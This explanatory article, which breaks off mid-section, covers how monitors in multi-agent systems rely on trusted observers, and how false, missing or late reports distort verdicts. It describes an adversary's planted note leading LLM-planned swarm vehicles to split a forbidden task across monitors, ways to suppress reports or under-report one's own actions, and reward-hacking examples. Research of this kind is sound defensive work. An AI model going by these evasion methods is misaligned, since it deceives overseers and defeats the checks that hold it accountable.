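# Trusted observers: whether a monitor can rely on reports of agent behaviour, and what follows when observers are compromised

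## What is a trusted observer, and why does a monitor need one?

In a multi-agent system, a monitor is a component that judges whether agents keep to the rules they have agreed on. An agent can be a trading program, a robot, a firm, a person or a software assistant built on a language model. Each agent pursues its own ends, and none controls all the others. Researchers call the rules norms. A norm sets out what an agent must, may or must not do. For example, it may require an agent to pay an invoice within a week or to buy spare parts only from an approved supplier.

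A designer can try to make violations impossible, as when an auction program refuses every bid that arrives after the deadline. Researchers call this regimentation. It takes away much of the agents' freedom to act, and only agents built to fit the system can join it. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves agents able to break the rules but threatens a penalty if they do. Independent businesses can rarely regiment one another, so they mostly depend on enforcement. Penalties deter agents only if someone detects breaches, which is the monitor's job.

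A monitor rarely has direct access to the behaviour it evaluates. A program that checks a supply contract, for example, cannot observe a mechanic fitting a part. It relies on reports that an event happened or a condition holds. These reports come from observers, which can be banks, sensors, message gateways, logs, people or other agents. An observer only supplies reports, which the monitor then evaluates. A *trusted* observer is one whose reports the parties have agreed to treat as accurate.

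That agreement matters because the monitor's verdict can be no more reliable than the reports it is based on. An observer is compromised if an intruder takes it over or if it has its own reasons to distort the facts, and an innocent party may be penalised as a result.

### Four roles, and agents as black boxes

Earlier designs for monitoring contracts tended to place one independent, trusted intermediary between the parties, often with little discussion of why anyone should trust it. Modgil, Oren and colleagues discuss trust much more explicitly in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, a 2015 paper that extends a 2009 conference version. They wanted a general framework for many kinds of contract and made trust in observers one of its stated requirements.

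The framework has four roles. Agents are the parties whose behaviour is being checked. Observers watch the surrounding world and the messages between agents, and send reports to monitors. A monitor compares the reports with the rules and works out whether each rule is in force, kept, broken or no longer in force. When it finds a violation, it reports the violation and the names of the agents responsible to a manager, who imposes the sanction.

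The observer's role is deliberately limited. Observers stand outside the system of rules and only tell the monitor whether a given condition holds, without processing what they report. Almost anything can therefore serve as an observer, and Modgil and colleagues list internet sites, human agents and banks among the candidates.

The agents are black boxes whose internal state the monitor cannot see. The framework assumes only that the rules have certain standard parts and that the agents can agree on what counts as keeping a rule and on who will observe and monitor. Other approaches need much more. Proving before a program runs that it will never break a rule requires either the program's code or a formal specification of the program. Checking an agent's deliberation, as opposed to its actions, requires access to its architecture and at least part of its internal state. A designer with that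 kind of access may even be able to build the rule into the agent and do without penalties.

In an open system, a monitor can't count on access to agents' internal workings. A firm that joins a supply chain is unlikely to hand over the code of its purchasing software, and people may make some of its decisions anyway. The only evidence left is outward behaviour, which the monitor learns about through observers. A monitor that treats agents as black boxes therefore has to trust the observers instead of the agents.

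### The purchase contract

Modgil and colleagues illustrate the problem using a small contract for the sale of goods. The purchaser has a buyer, B, who places and cancels orders, and a finance department, F, which pays for them. The supplier is S. Within seven days of S notifying B that the goods are in stock, either B must cancel the order, or B must accept it and F must pay S. The obligation no longer applies if S goes bankrupt. Otherwise, if neither happens in time, someone has broken the contract.

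The monitor could treat a message from F to S announcing the payment as proof that F has paid. Messages are easy to observe, but F can send one and keep the money. The monitor then records the obligation as fulfilled and F escapes the penalty, which Modgil and colleagues call *sanction avoidance*. The observer correctly reported a message that F did send, so the mistake lies in the parties' choice to count that message as payment.

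Suppose they agree instead that F has paid when the money is in S's account. F then gains nothing by falsely announcing payment. But if the manager relies on S to report the deposit, S can take the money and say nothing, and the manager will punish F even though F has paid. This is *sanction imposition*, and S may well profit from it.

The remedy is to let the money in the account still decide whether payment has occurred, but to have somebody else report it. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, a 2009 companion paper by Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues, gives this job to the bank. In its example, which has the same structure, a repair site owes money for aircraft engine parts. In the contract, both parties entrust the bank with reporting payment if and only if it has occurred. This protects the supplier against reports of payments that did not happen, and the payer against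 the omission of payments that did. Meneguzzi and colleagues contrast the bank with the two trading parties, either of which might gain from misreporting, and on this reasoning the bank would gain nothing by it.

| What counts as payment | Who reports it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| F's message announcing payment | Any observer of messages | F announces a payment and never makes it (sanction avoidance) |
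| Money in S's account | S | S receives the money and stays silent (sanction imposition) |
| Money in S's account | The bank | Neither party can cheat alone, provided the bank reports accurately |

Both abuses matter because they discourage parties from joining the system. F will not want to join if it might be fined after it has paid, and S will not want to join if customers can avoid paying. The sums can be large, as in the aircraft engine aftercare contracts that Meneguzzi and colleagues used as their case study, which are worth millions of euros and run for several years.

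Modgil and colleagues conclude from this example that the agents must agree on which features of the world count as fulfilling or violating a rule, and on who is trusted to observe those features accurately and report them.

The requirement about features is based on the philosopher John Searle's analysis of social institutions in terms of rules of the form "X counts as Y". A deposit is a physical or electronic fact that discharges an obligation only because the people concerned have agreed that it does. Recording that agreement explicitly also makes it harder for a punished party to contest the sanction later, for instance in court.

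The requirement about observers is separate from the one about facts, and parties can meet one while handling the other badly. If F and S settle on money in the account but leave S to report it, they have chosen a sensible fact and a poor observer. The observer requirement is that the parties agree on whom to trust. Their agreement can't by itself make the observer accurate.

### How a rule becomes a network

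A contract clause is too imprecise for a program, so in the framework a component called the mapper translates each rule in advance into a transition network. This is a set of states joined by labelled arrows, or arcs. Every rule gets the same five states: *abstract* (the rule exists but applies to no particular case yet), *activated*, *violated*, *not violated* and *expired*. Arcs run in both directions between *violated* and *not violated* because some rules apply continuously. For example, a driver who must keep left can break the rule and then comply again on the same journey.

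To build the network, the mapper takes a rule apart into a type (obligation or permission), a target (the agents it applies to) and three conditions. Writing T for the day on which S gives notice, the conditions of the purchase rule are:

- Activation: S has notified B that the goods are in stock.
- Norm condition: B has cancelled, OR (B has accepted AND F has paid), OR now ≤ T + 7.
- Expiration: B has cancelled, OR (B has accepted AND F has paid), OR now > T + 7, OR S is bankrupt.

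The norm condition describes the situations in which the obligation is not violated. Its last clause keeps F from counting as a defaulter on day one, when F still has plenty of time to pay. Bankruptcy belongs under expiration because S might go bankrupt after giving notice, and a test at activation would miss that.

To find the violations, the mapper negates the norm condition. B has not cancelled, the week is over, and either the acceptance or the payment is missing. That "either" splits into two cases, and each case gets an arc of its own:

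- not cancelled AND not accepted AND now > T + 7
- not cancelled AND not paid AND now > T + 7

The label on the arc is also a simple explanation of the verdict. A missing acceptance suggests that B is at fault, and a missing payment suggests that F is. This is only a rough guide to blame, since both labels fit if B never replied and F reasonably never paid for an order nobody had accepted.

Observers enter at the next step. The mapper attaches to each elementary fact, which the paper writes as β, one observer and one message:

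β ↦ (Ob_β, M_β)

To find out whether a fact β holds, the monitor waits for the message M_β from the observer Ob_β. Each fact has exactly one observer. An arc labelled with several facts opens when the monitor's store contains the matching message for every fact, each sent by that fact's observer.

The reason Modgil and colleagues give for writing observers' names into the arcs is mostly bookkeeping. One monitor may serve several contracts at once, and two contracts may contain the same condition but rely on different observers. The monitor uses the names to determine which observers to subscribe to and which network an incoming report belongs to. The names were not intended as a defence against false reports, but they do mean that S's report of payment has no effect when the contract names the bank.

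In one example run, the contract names a message gateway as the observer for notices, acceptances and cancellations, S's bank for payments, a calendar service for the date, and a public register for bankruptcies.

1. On day 0, S notifies B that the goods are in stock, and the gateway reports the notice. The monitor copies the abstract network, fills in the details of this order and moves the copy to *activated*. The calendar service confirms that the week has not run out, so the copy moves on to *not violated*.
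2. On day 2, B accepts. The gateway reports the acceptance and the monitor stores the report, but no arc opens, because acceptance without payment satisfies nothing.
3. On day 5, F pays and the bank reports the deposit. The store now holds both the acceptance and the payment, each from the right observer. The copy moves to *expired*, and because it arrives there from *not violated*, the monitor can report that the obligation expired fulfilled.

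If F doesn't pay, the copy stays in the same state on day 5. On day 8 the calendar service reports that the week is over, which opens two arcs, one to *violated* because the payment is missing and one to *expired* because the deadline has passed. The monitor's algorithm tries the arc to *violated* first. Otherwise F could clear its debt by waiting for the deadline to pass. The copy then moves from *violated* to *expired*, and the manager has grounds to sanction F.

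The monitor would take the same steps on day 8 if F had paid but the bank's report had never arrived. It would take the same steps as on day 5 if the bank reported a deposit that F never made. None of the five states stands for "unknown", and the arcs depend on the messages in the store, not on what has happened in the account.

Modgil and colleagues built a working prototype, and one of its tests shows how easily a monitor can end up relying on the agent's own word. The test is set in aircraft maintenance, where a service site called Heathhedge must repair an engine within seven days of receiving an order from a manufacturer called Rolling Royce. An observer program relays the messages that the firms exchange. In the test, which compressed each day into a minute, Heathhedge sent a message on the fourth "day" announcing that the repair was complete, and the monitor reported the obligation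 as fulfilled. The paper calls this choice of observation "unwise" because Heathhedge could have sent the same message without touching the engine, as with F's empty announcement.

The prototype ran four scenarios: an obligation kept, an obligation broken, a prohibition broken and a permission used. The observer relayed the messages correctly in all four, so the scenarios are reasonable evidence that the networks and the algorithm work with good reports, but they don't test the effect of bad ones.

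### What the trust rests on

Why should anyone believe the bank? The two papers offer a few grounds, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the basic sense, trust is agreement. Modgil and colleagues describe the parties' choice of observers as a declaration of trust. That choice settles in advance whose report will decide the matter, so neither F nor S can complain afterwards that the monitor relied on the wrong source. But both parties can be mistaken about an observer they agreed on. If an intruder controls the bank's reporting software, the monitor can't rely on its reports, even though the agreement remains in force.

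A better reason to trust an observer is that it has no stake in the outcome. A bank that gains nothing by lying has no obvious motive to lie, but this assumption can fail. In the purchase contract, the account belongs to S, so the bank might favour S, its customer, over F, with whom it has no relationship. This concern is perhaps small here, because most banks would lose far more from a reputation for false statements than they could gain by pleasing one supplier. It might be larger with a less prominent observer. A disinterested observer can also make mistakes or be hacked. Even if the bank has no stake in what it reports, F and S do, and either may try to influence it.

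The last ground is that observers can be subject to rules themselves. Modgil and colleagues point out that a norm can govern an observer's behaviour, with other observers watching it and a sanction if it misreports. Their example is PayPal, a payment company that the online marketplace eBay owned for many years. Somebody in a dispute with eBay has good reason to be wary of payment reports from its subsidiary. Modgil and colleagues suggest that this person is more likely to accept the reports if an explicit rule requires PayPal to report correctly and it is penalised when it does not. The framework can accommodate this because an observer in one contract can be an agent in another. However, a further observer is then needed to report on PayPal, and the framework has no account of where that series should end or how well such rules work.

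The system uses none of these grounds once it is running. The test that opens an arc checks only for a matching message from the named observer. It doesn't compare the message with a second source, since each fact has only one observer, and it includes no record of how often the observer has been right. The test requires that a report come from the bank, but the paper doesn't describe how the monitor could tell the bank's report from a good forgery.

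Both papers are careful in what they claim. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that trusted observers provide "some degree of certainty" that a reported violation is real. Modgil and colleagues mention earlier work by Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum that treats observers as fallible and combines their reports to estimate the most likely state of a contract, but they leave that possibility out of their own framework. The framework does show exactly where its network depends on trust, because each elementary fact comes from one named observer. An attacker who wants a particular verdict can read the same network to see which observer to target.

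### Hashes, signatures, Byzantine faults and three properties of a record

Any attempt to make observers more dependable, or to reduce how much a monitor must trust them, uses a few ideas from cryptography and distributed computing.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data into a string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as its fingerprint. According to *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it should be infeasible with an approved function to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. A monitor that keeps only the hash of a bank statement can therefore check a year later whether the statement it is given is the same one.

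A *digital signature* ties a piece of data to a signer, who produces it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer can't easily disown it later. A signature on the bank's report would fill the gap in the monitor's test, although the signer could be anyone who holds the bank's secret key.

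A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary misbehaviour by a component, which includes sending false messages and sending conflicting messages to different parties. It is much harder to handle than a crash, in which a component stops. A bank server with a Byzantine fault might tell the monitor that F has paid and tell S that F has not.

A record can have three distinct properties that people often confuse. It has *integrity* if nobody has altered it since it was made, *truth* if it matches what happened, and *completeness* if nothing relevant is missing.

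Hashes and signatures help directly with integrity, but only indirectly, if at all, with the other two. Suppose the bank signs a statement that F paid on day 5, when F paid nothing. The signature is valid and the statement is unaltered, but it is false. Or suppose the bank signs a list of the week's deposits and leaves out F's payment. Every line on the list can be genuine and correct, and the monitor will still find F in breach.

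## What does a monitor conclude when reports are false, missing or late?

In the purchase contract, a payment affects the verdict only after the money reaches S's account, the bank's software registers the deposit, the bank sends a report, a network carries the report to the monitor, and the monitor matches it to an arc. More generally, information passes from an event to a sensor, then to an observer, and then through a channel to the monitor. A fault at any of these points can lead to a wrong verdict, and the monitor often can't determine from the reports alone where the fault is, or whether there is one.

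### From the event to the monitor

An honest observer can make false reports if its input is false. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control room received old sensor values during the attack, so everything looked normal to the operators and to any alarm software.

An observer can also have accurate readings but misreport them, either because it gains from doing so or because an intruder controls it. In a forgery, someone else sends the false report in the observer's name. Signatures help against forgery, but not against an observer that lies or has been deceived.

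An honest observer with good instruments may still see too little. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives small examples in which a machine has one light for "running" and another for "stopped", and an observer sees the lights but not the internal errors. If the machine stops after every error, and never for any other reason, the observer can infer the error from the lights. If the machine carries on exactly as before, the observer cannot detect the error, because the lights look the same with or without it. If the machine always stops after an error but may take any length of time to do so, the observer will eventually learn of every error, but can never rule one out while the light still shows "running".

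The message gateway in the purchase contract has this kind of partial view of payments, since it sees only what F announces.

Reports can then be lost or altered on their way to the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) sorts channel faults into four basic kinds: the channel drops an item, swaps two neighbouring items, replaces one item with another, or repeats one. These faults can occur without an attacker. The paper mentions that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover mission sometimes arrive out of order. Gaps in drone data can cause spurious readings, and engineers have had to tune monitors by hand to cope. Some systems drop reports by design. According to *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020), a real-time system may reduce its monitoring to keep to its schedule.

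When a rule has a deadline, delay is a fault even if the report is true. If F pays on day 7 and the bank's report arrives on day 9, the monitor has already given its verdict. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes holding messages back and sorting them before use as a naive remedy for reordering. One difficulty is that the monitor has to decide how long to wait for a message that may never come.

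An attacker can cause any of these channel faults deliberately. Suppressing reports is probably the most convenient, since it requires neither a stolen key nor a convincing imitation of the observer, and the reports that remain are all genuine.

### How much each source is worth

A designer who can't rely on every link has to decide how much weight to give each kind of source. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, considers this for tasks that AI agents carry out together with people and software tools. The paper distinguishes an agent's own report, the record of a gateway that the agent's actions pass through, a receipt from an outside system, and the report of a separate observer. Brömme doesn't rank them, but does list what bears on whether one source is independent of another. The criteria include who controls the source, how well it authenticates and protects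 its records, and whether it could fail for the same reason as the other source. Applied to a payment by F, they suggest the following order, from weakest to strongest:

1. F announces that it has paid. F controls this self-report and profits if the monitor accepts it. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, calls self-reporting "useful, but insufficient".
2. A payment gateway logs F's instruction to pay. F doesn't write the entry itself, but the entry shows only that an instruction went out, and F's own firm may run the gateway.
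3. S's system issues a receipt for the money. This is evidence of the result, and F has no control over it, although S may have reasons of its own to keep quiet.
4. The bank, as a separate observer, reports the deposit. It is on neither side of the contract and doesn't depend on either party's equipment.

This order is only a starting point, because a lot depends on who runs the source. A report from a "separate" observer on F's own servers would be weaker evidence than a receipt from S. Extra sources help only if they don't share a weak point, so five logs on one compromised server are worth little more than one.

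Sources of different kinds can contradict each other. In one of Brömme's examples, an agent reports that a sensitive action failed, but the gateway recorded sending the request and the outside system recorded receiving it. If the rules name the gateway and the receipt as the required sources, the monitor treats the action as having happened and issues a separate notice about the conflict. If the rules don't specify which source takes priority, the answer is normally "unknown".

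Brömme states that the scheme can't provide meaningful assurance if a single adversary controls the monitored process, all the sources and the baseline (the authorised statement of what should happen). The sources' agreement with one another and with the baseline would then prove nothing. Both of Brömme's papers are conceptual designs without experiments, so it remains unclear how much such distinctions improve detection in practice.

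### Reading silence as a negative

A monitor also has to interpret the absence of a report. The prototype that Modgil and colleagues built treats an event as not having happened if no report of it has arrived. Programmers call this negation as failure, because a negative statement counts as true whenever the program fails to establish the positive one. Without this convention, an observer would have to keep confirming that each forbidden event had still not occurred. But when a report is lost, the monitor concludes that the event did not happen, which may be wrong.

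Which party the false statement harms depends on the rule. In the prototype's aerospace contract, a repair order obliges the repair site Heathhedge to complete the repair within seven days, forbids it to order parts from the manufacturer Cmans, and permits it to order them from another manufacturer, Loylands. If the report of a timely repair is lost, the monitor wrongly finds Heathhedge in violation, but if the lost report is of an order to Cmans, the monitor wrongly clears it.

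The table below shows the verdicts for three rules from the two contracts. Modgil and colleagues ran the prototype only with accurate reports, so these verdicts are deduced from how the networks operate.

| Fault | Purchase contract: F must pay within a week | Aerospace contract: Heathhedge must repair within a week | Aerospace contract: Heathhedge must not buy from Cmans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true report never arrives | F paid. Verdict: violated | Heathhedge did the repair. Verdict: violated | Heathhedge bought from Cmans. Verdict: not violated |
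| A true report arrives after the week is over | F paid. Verdict: violated | Heathhedge did the repair. Verdict: violated | Heathhedge bought from Cmans. Verdict: violated, but late |
| The observer reports an event that never happened | F did not pay. Verdict: fulfilled | Heathhedge did no repair. Verdict: fulfilled | Heathhedge bought nothing. Verdict: violated |
| The report that activates the rule never arrives | F did not pay. No verdict | Heathhedge did no repair. No verdict | Heathhedge bought from Cmans. No verdict |

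A late report does more lasting harm under the two obligations than under the ban. When an obligation expires, the monitor deletes its copy of the network, so a payment report that arrives on day 9 has no effect. The ban has no expiry date, so a late report of the purchase still leads to the right verdict eventually.

The last row of the table matters because the same report of a repair order triggers all of Heathhedge's rules. An attacker who blocks that one message disables them all without interfering with any report about repairs or parts.

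Errors in reports about facts other than the parties' actions matter too. If S goes bankrupt on day 3 and the public register's report never arrives, the monitor will find F in breach of an obligation that no longer exists. If the calendar service jumps ahead by two days, the monitor can find F in breach while F still has time to pay.

A monitor that requires a positive report of non-payment can still reach the wrong verdict. In the framework's formal definition, "F has not paid" is a condition with its own observer and message, so the bank could confirm on day 8 that no payment had come in. If F has defaulted and somebody blocks that confirmation, the monitor cannot follow the arc to *violated*. It follows the arc to *expired* instead, because the week is over, and reports the obligation as fulfilled. This default favours the debtor and the prototype's favours the creditor, but both give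 a definite verdict without the evidence for one.

Brömme's design avoids this by checking separately whether a matching report exists and whether the monitor could have received one. If the bank's reporting line worked all week and delivered nothing about F, the payment counts as "unobserved". That may justify an inquiry, but it doesn't prove that F failed to pay. If the line was down on day 5, or if nobody knows whether it was working, the payment counts as "unknown". A verdict of "violated" requires actual evidence of something contrary to the rule.

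To judge whether reports are missing, a monitor needs to know which reports should exist. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as the share of expected events that have at least one confirmed report. The list of expected events has to come from somewhere other than the reports. If a firm receives ten orders and the monitor hears of eight, a list compiled from the reports will show coverage of eight out of eight. Even with an independent list, the measure leaves out events that nobody thought to expect.

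### Why a monitor must be able to abstain

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* that no monitor, however clever, can do without the verdict "unknown" if an attacker can suppress reports. In their model, several nodes each observe local events and send reports to a central verifier, which acts as the monitor. The attacker can delay, reorder or drop reports and cut nodes off, but it can't forge or alter reports. The nodes are honest, so the result doesn't depend on any observer lying.

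In this model, violations are much easier to establish than compliance. Every report that arrives is true, so the monitor can conclude that a violation occurred if the reports it has add up to one, but it can't rule out a violation while other reports may be missing.

Each verdict in the model therefore gives a result for the rule ("violation", "no violation" or "unknown") and a status for the evidence (intact, degraded, incomplete or unavailable). Kekatos and colleagues are most concerned about a *silent false all-clear*, in which the monitor returns "no violation, evidence intact" although the full record of events contains a violation. They consider it worse than a missed detection because nobody receiving the verdict can distinguish it from a genuine all-clear.

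They then define three properties that anyone would want in a monitor:

- A monitor is *sound* if it never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation that has not occurred.
- It is *decisive* if it never answers "unknown".
- It is *available* if it answers by every deadline.

They prove that no monitor can have all three, and they call this result a trilemma. Soundness covers both kinds of error, so a monitor can't avoid the problem by raising an alarm whenever a report might be missing.

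The proof compares two situations that look identical to the monitor. Suppose the Research and Sales departments of a firm share a daily spending limit of 100,000 euros. They use different banks, each bank reports its department's spending, and the monitor must give a verdict at midnight. On both Monday and Tuesday, Research spends 60,000 euros and its bank's report arrives. On Monday, Sales also spends 60,000 euros, but an attacker blocks the report. On Tuesday, Sales spends nothing, so its bank has nothing to report.

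At midnight on either day, the monitor has only one report of 60,000 euros, so it must give the same verdict on both days. "No violation" would silently miss a real violation on Monday, and "violation" would be a false accusation on Tuesday. "Unknown" is sound on both days but not decisive, and waiting for more evidence means missing the deadline. The general proof takes a smallest possible set of events that amounts to a violation and compares two cases, one in which the attacker blocks the report of one of those events and one in which that event never happens.

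The result depends on three assumptions. The evidence must come from at least two nodes, because a single bank serving both departments could check the limit itself without any evidence having to travel. Delays must have no upper limit, because if every report had to arrive within an hour, the monitor could learn something from a report that was still missing after that hour. And there must be a deadline, because a monitor that can wait indefinitely need not answer on incomplete evidence. These assumptions fit some cases better than others. For example, the operators of a robot in flight usually face a deadline, while the parties to a disputed invoice can often wait another week for the bank's records.

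Monitors could already give answers such as "unknown". Bollig's lecture notes use a question mark as the verdict when an observer's information fits both a violation and compliance. In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) developed a monitor with a third truth value for messages that arrive late or not at all. Kekatos and colleagues focus on how a monitor can first establish that its evidence is complete enough for a definite answer. A monitor that can't establish this should abstain.

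### How a monitor can detect missing reports

The basic tool is a sequence number. Each node numbers its reports in order, so a monitor that holds reports 1, 2 and 4 from a bank can be certain that report 3 exists and has not arrived. This test never raises a false alarm, because an honest node doesn't skip numbers. It can't show whether report 3 is lost or only late, but either way the monitor shouldn't declare that all is well.

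Numbering alone does not reveal a missing report at the end of a sequence. If the attacker blocks report 4 and the bank sends nothing afterwards, the monitor holds reports 1, 2 and 3, with no gap between them. Each node therefore also sends a short summary at regular intervals, giving the highest number it has used and the time up to which that number is valid. When the monitor receives a summary that reads "four reports up to 18:00", it can immediately detect that report 4 is missing.

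The attacker can also block the summaries, so the monitor needs a timeout. If a node's summary doesn't arrive in time, the monitor marks that node's evidence as unavailable. A timeout is less reliable than a gap in the numbers, since a slow network can look like an attack. The timeout also has to run on the monitor's own clock, because if the monitor measured time by messages from the nodes, an attacker could stop the clock by silencing them.

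A node can still be silent for a short time before the timeout expires. To cover this gap, Kekatos and colleagues attach each verdict to the latest time for which every node's evidence is complete, which they call the evidence frontier. Suppose it is 18:05 and the node furthest behind has sent summaries covering events up to 18:00. The monitor can declare no violation up to 18:00, but it makes no claim about the last five minutes. If one node stays silent, the frontier stops moving, and the old verdict remains correct for its period but becomes steadily less useful.

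Summaries also let the monitor show that something did not happen, such as the payment of an invoice. The lack of a report that F paid does not prove by itself that F didn't. But suppose the bank's summary covers the whole week, and the monitor holds every report up to the number in the summary. If none of them mentions a payment by F and the bank is honest, the bank received no payment from F that week, and the monitor can find F in breach.

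Summaries add one message per node per window, where a window is the interval between summaries. Kekatos and colleagues show that this is essentially the minimum. A node that sends nothing during a window might have seen a decisive event, so a sound monitor can't rule out a violation for that window. One summary is enough to account for all the node's reports, but the monitor must still receive the reports of the events to detect a violation.

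### Tests on a robot swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tried the protocol on a simulated surveillance mission, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The mission uses a swarm of three aerial vehicles and one ground vehicle. Each vehicle has a language model that plans its tasks and conventional software that steers it. The mission orders forbid the swarm to assemble a complete intelligence profile of a certain facility without approval, limit the swarm's total radio emissions, and require authorisation before any vehicle enters a sensitive zone.

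During the mission, one vehicle retrieves a note, planted by an adversary, with instructions to divide the forbidden collection task among the swarm. The language models accept the note as guidance. Each vehicle gathers one part of the profile, which it is allowed to do, so its monitor correctly finds no violation. The four vehicles' combined actions break the rule, but each monitor, though honest, again sees only part of what happened.

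The comparison covered nine violations across three runs: one without communication faults, one in which the network dropped a decisive report, and one with a jammed vehicle. Monitors on the individual vehicles gave a silent false all-clear for all nine. A central monitor that combined whatever reports reached it did so for three, and the protocol with numbering, summaries and timeouts did so for none.

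The researchers also removed the safeguards one at a time. Without the check for gaps in the numbers, the protocol gave one silent false all-clear in the run with the dropped report and none in the run with the jammed vehicle. Without the monitor's own clock, it gave none in the run with the dropped report and two in the run with the jammed vehicle. Each safeguard dealt with one kind of fault, so neither could replace the other.

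In another experiment, researchers varied what the vehicles transmitted. The monitor gave a verdict at regular intervals, and the researchers counted its false all-clears and abstentions across the three runs.

| What each vehicle sends | Bytes per vehicle per window | Silent false all-clears | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All event reports and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half of the event reports and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
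| Only the summary | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All event reports without the summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the summary cuts traffic by less than seven per cent and leads to 25 silent false all-clears. In one of the faulty runs, the dropped report was the vehicle's last, so only the summary could have revealed the loss. In the other, the monitor expected no regular message from the jammed vehicle, so it could not notice the silence. Cutting back on event reports instead keeps the monitor sound, but it abstains every time and is therefore of little use. Even with full reporting it abstained in 26 of 69 verdicts, so operators need a plan for handling "unknown" verdicts.

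Changes in the group of observers cause a similar ambiguity. In another test, each vehicle had one sector to watch, and the rule required the swarm to cover every sector. One vehicle either left the mission, so that its sector went unwatched, or kept watching while an attacker jammed it. In both cases, the monitor received no reports from that vehicle. When the monitor treated the silent vehicle as having left and no longer counted it, it gave 24 false all-clears without warning over six missions. When it still counted the vehicle as a member, it gave none but left open 27 verdicts that it could have decided. Both problems disappeared when vehicles reported their arrival and departure in the same numbered stream as everything else. By the same reasoning, if F and S switch banks halfway through the contract, the monitor should receive that change as a numbered report too.

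The last test concerned the coordinators, intermediate machines that collect reports from nearby vehicles and forward them. The researchers destroyed a coordinator mid-mission, along with the reports it had not yet forwarded. If the coordinator had been numbering the reports, its destruction also removed any sign that reports were missing, and the loss could stay hidden for the rest of the mission, 22 verdicts in a row. When the vehicles numbered their own reports, the loss stayed hidden for 7 verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues had earlier thought that numbering by the vehicles would be enough, but this test showed that it wasn't. Only tying each verdict to the evidence frontier eliminated the false all-clears, but those verdicts ran 4.3 intervals behind on average.

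Whether the missing evidence could be recovered depended on when vehicles deleted their reports. When vehicles deleted a report as soon as the coordinator confirmed it, they had nothing to resend, and the monitor never reached a verdict for the affected period. When they kept each report until the monitor confirmed it, they could resend it, and the monitor resolved all six runs.

These experiments are small, with four vehicles, one mission and nine violations in the main comparison, and the three later tests simulate the network. The researchers also determined the correct answers by running essentially the same rule-checking code on the complete record, so the results are good evidence about the effects of missing reports but can't reveal mistakes made in writing the rules. The absence of false all-clears is more convincing than nine cases alone would make it because it agrees with the proofs,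 although the proofs assume honest nodes.

### When a node under-reports its own actions

Suppose a vehicle in the swarm exceeds its share of the radio budget and doesn't report some of its transmissions. It numbers the reports it does send 1, 2 and 3, and sends a summary on time giving the total as three. The monitor finds no gap or silence, so it marks the evidence as intact. Numbering can reveal a report lost on the way, but not an event the vehicle never reported, because that event has no number. The same would be true of a bank that received F's payment and left it out of its reports.

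Kekatos and colleagues discuss under-reporting in one sentence. They treat it as equivalent to the loss of a report, but only if an independent source can corroborate the event. For example, if a ground station also measures the vehicle's transmissions, the missing event appears in the station's reports. Anyone hiding the event would have to suppress those reports too, and the resulting gaps and timeouts could alert the monitor. Without such a source, the protocol can silently give a false all-clear, which it was designed to prevent.

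The companion paper by Kekatos and colleagues also leaves falsified evidence out of its main model. It assumes that the planted note can mislead the language model that plans a vehicle's tasks but can't affect the software that reports what the vehicle does. The one exception is an exploratory test in which a vehicle under-reports its emissions and an independent observer supplies the corroboration.

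## What happens when the watched agent can reach its own observer?

A vehicle that under-reports its own emissions leaves out exactly the events that would count against it. A random fault is much less dangerous, even when it produces the same number of wrong reports, because it doesn't select events this way.

Suppose F owes S 1,000 payments and misses 20 of them. If 2 per cent of the bank's reports are wrong at random, the monitor receives about 20 wrong reports. Nearly all of them concern payments F did make and lead to false accusations, but the monitor will usually still catch at least 19 of the 20 defaults. Now suppose F can alter the bank's reports and changes only those about the 20 missed payments. Again 20 reports are wrong, but the monitor catches no defaults.

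Random errors are also easier to correct. An engineer can estimate the error rate from cases with known answers, or average repeated measurements. Neither method works well if the errors depend on what the agent is doing. An error rate measured while F was paying on time is a poor guide to the error rate after F stops paying.

If an agent can influence the reports about it, a good record is also no longer reliable evidence of good behaviour. If F's managers earn a bonus for a clean compliance record, they can get it by paying or by changing the reports, and a rise in favourable reports could result from either. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they use reports to train an agent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good report, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

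### True reward and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) puts this problem into mathematical form. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. One of the paper's examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

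The model separates two quantities. In each situation, or state, *s*, the *true reward* Ṙ(s) measures how well the agent is doing by the designers' standards. The *observed reward* R̂(s) is the number that the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state, but in a corrupt state it can turn any reward into any other. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. For a monitor, the true reward corresponds to what happened, and the observed reward corresponds to the report.

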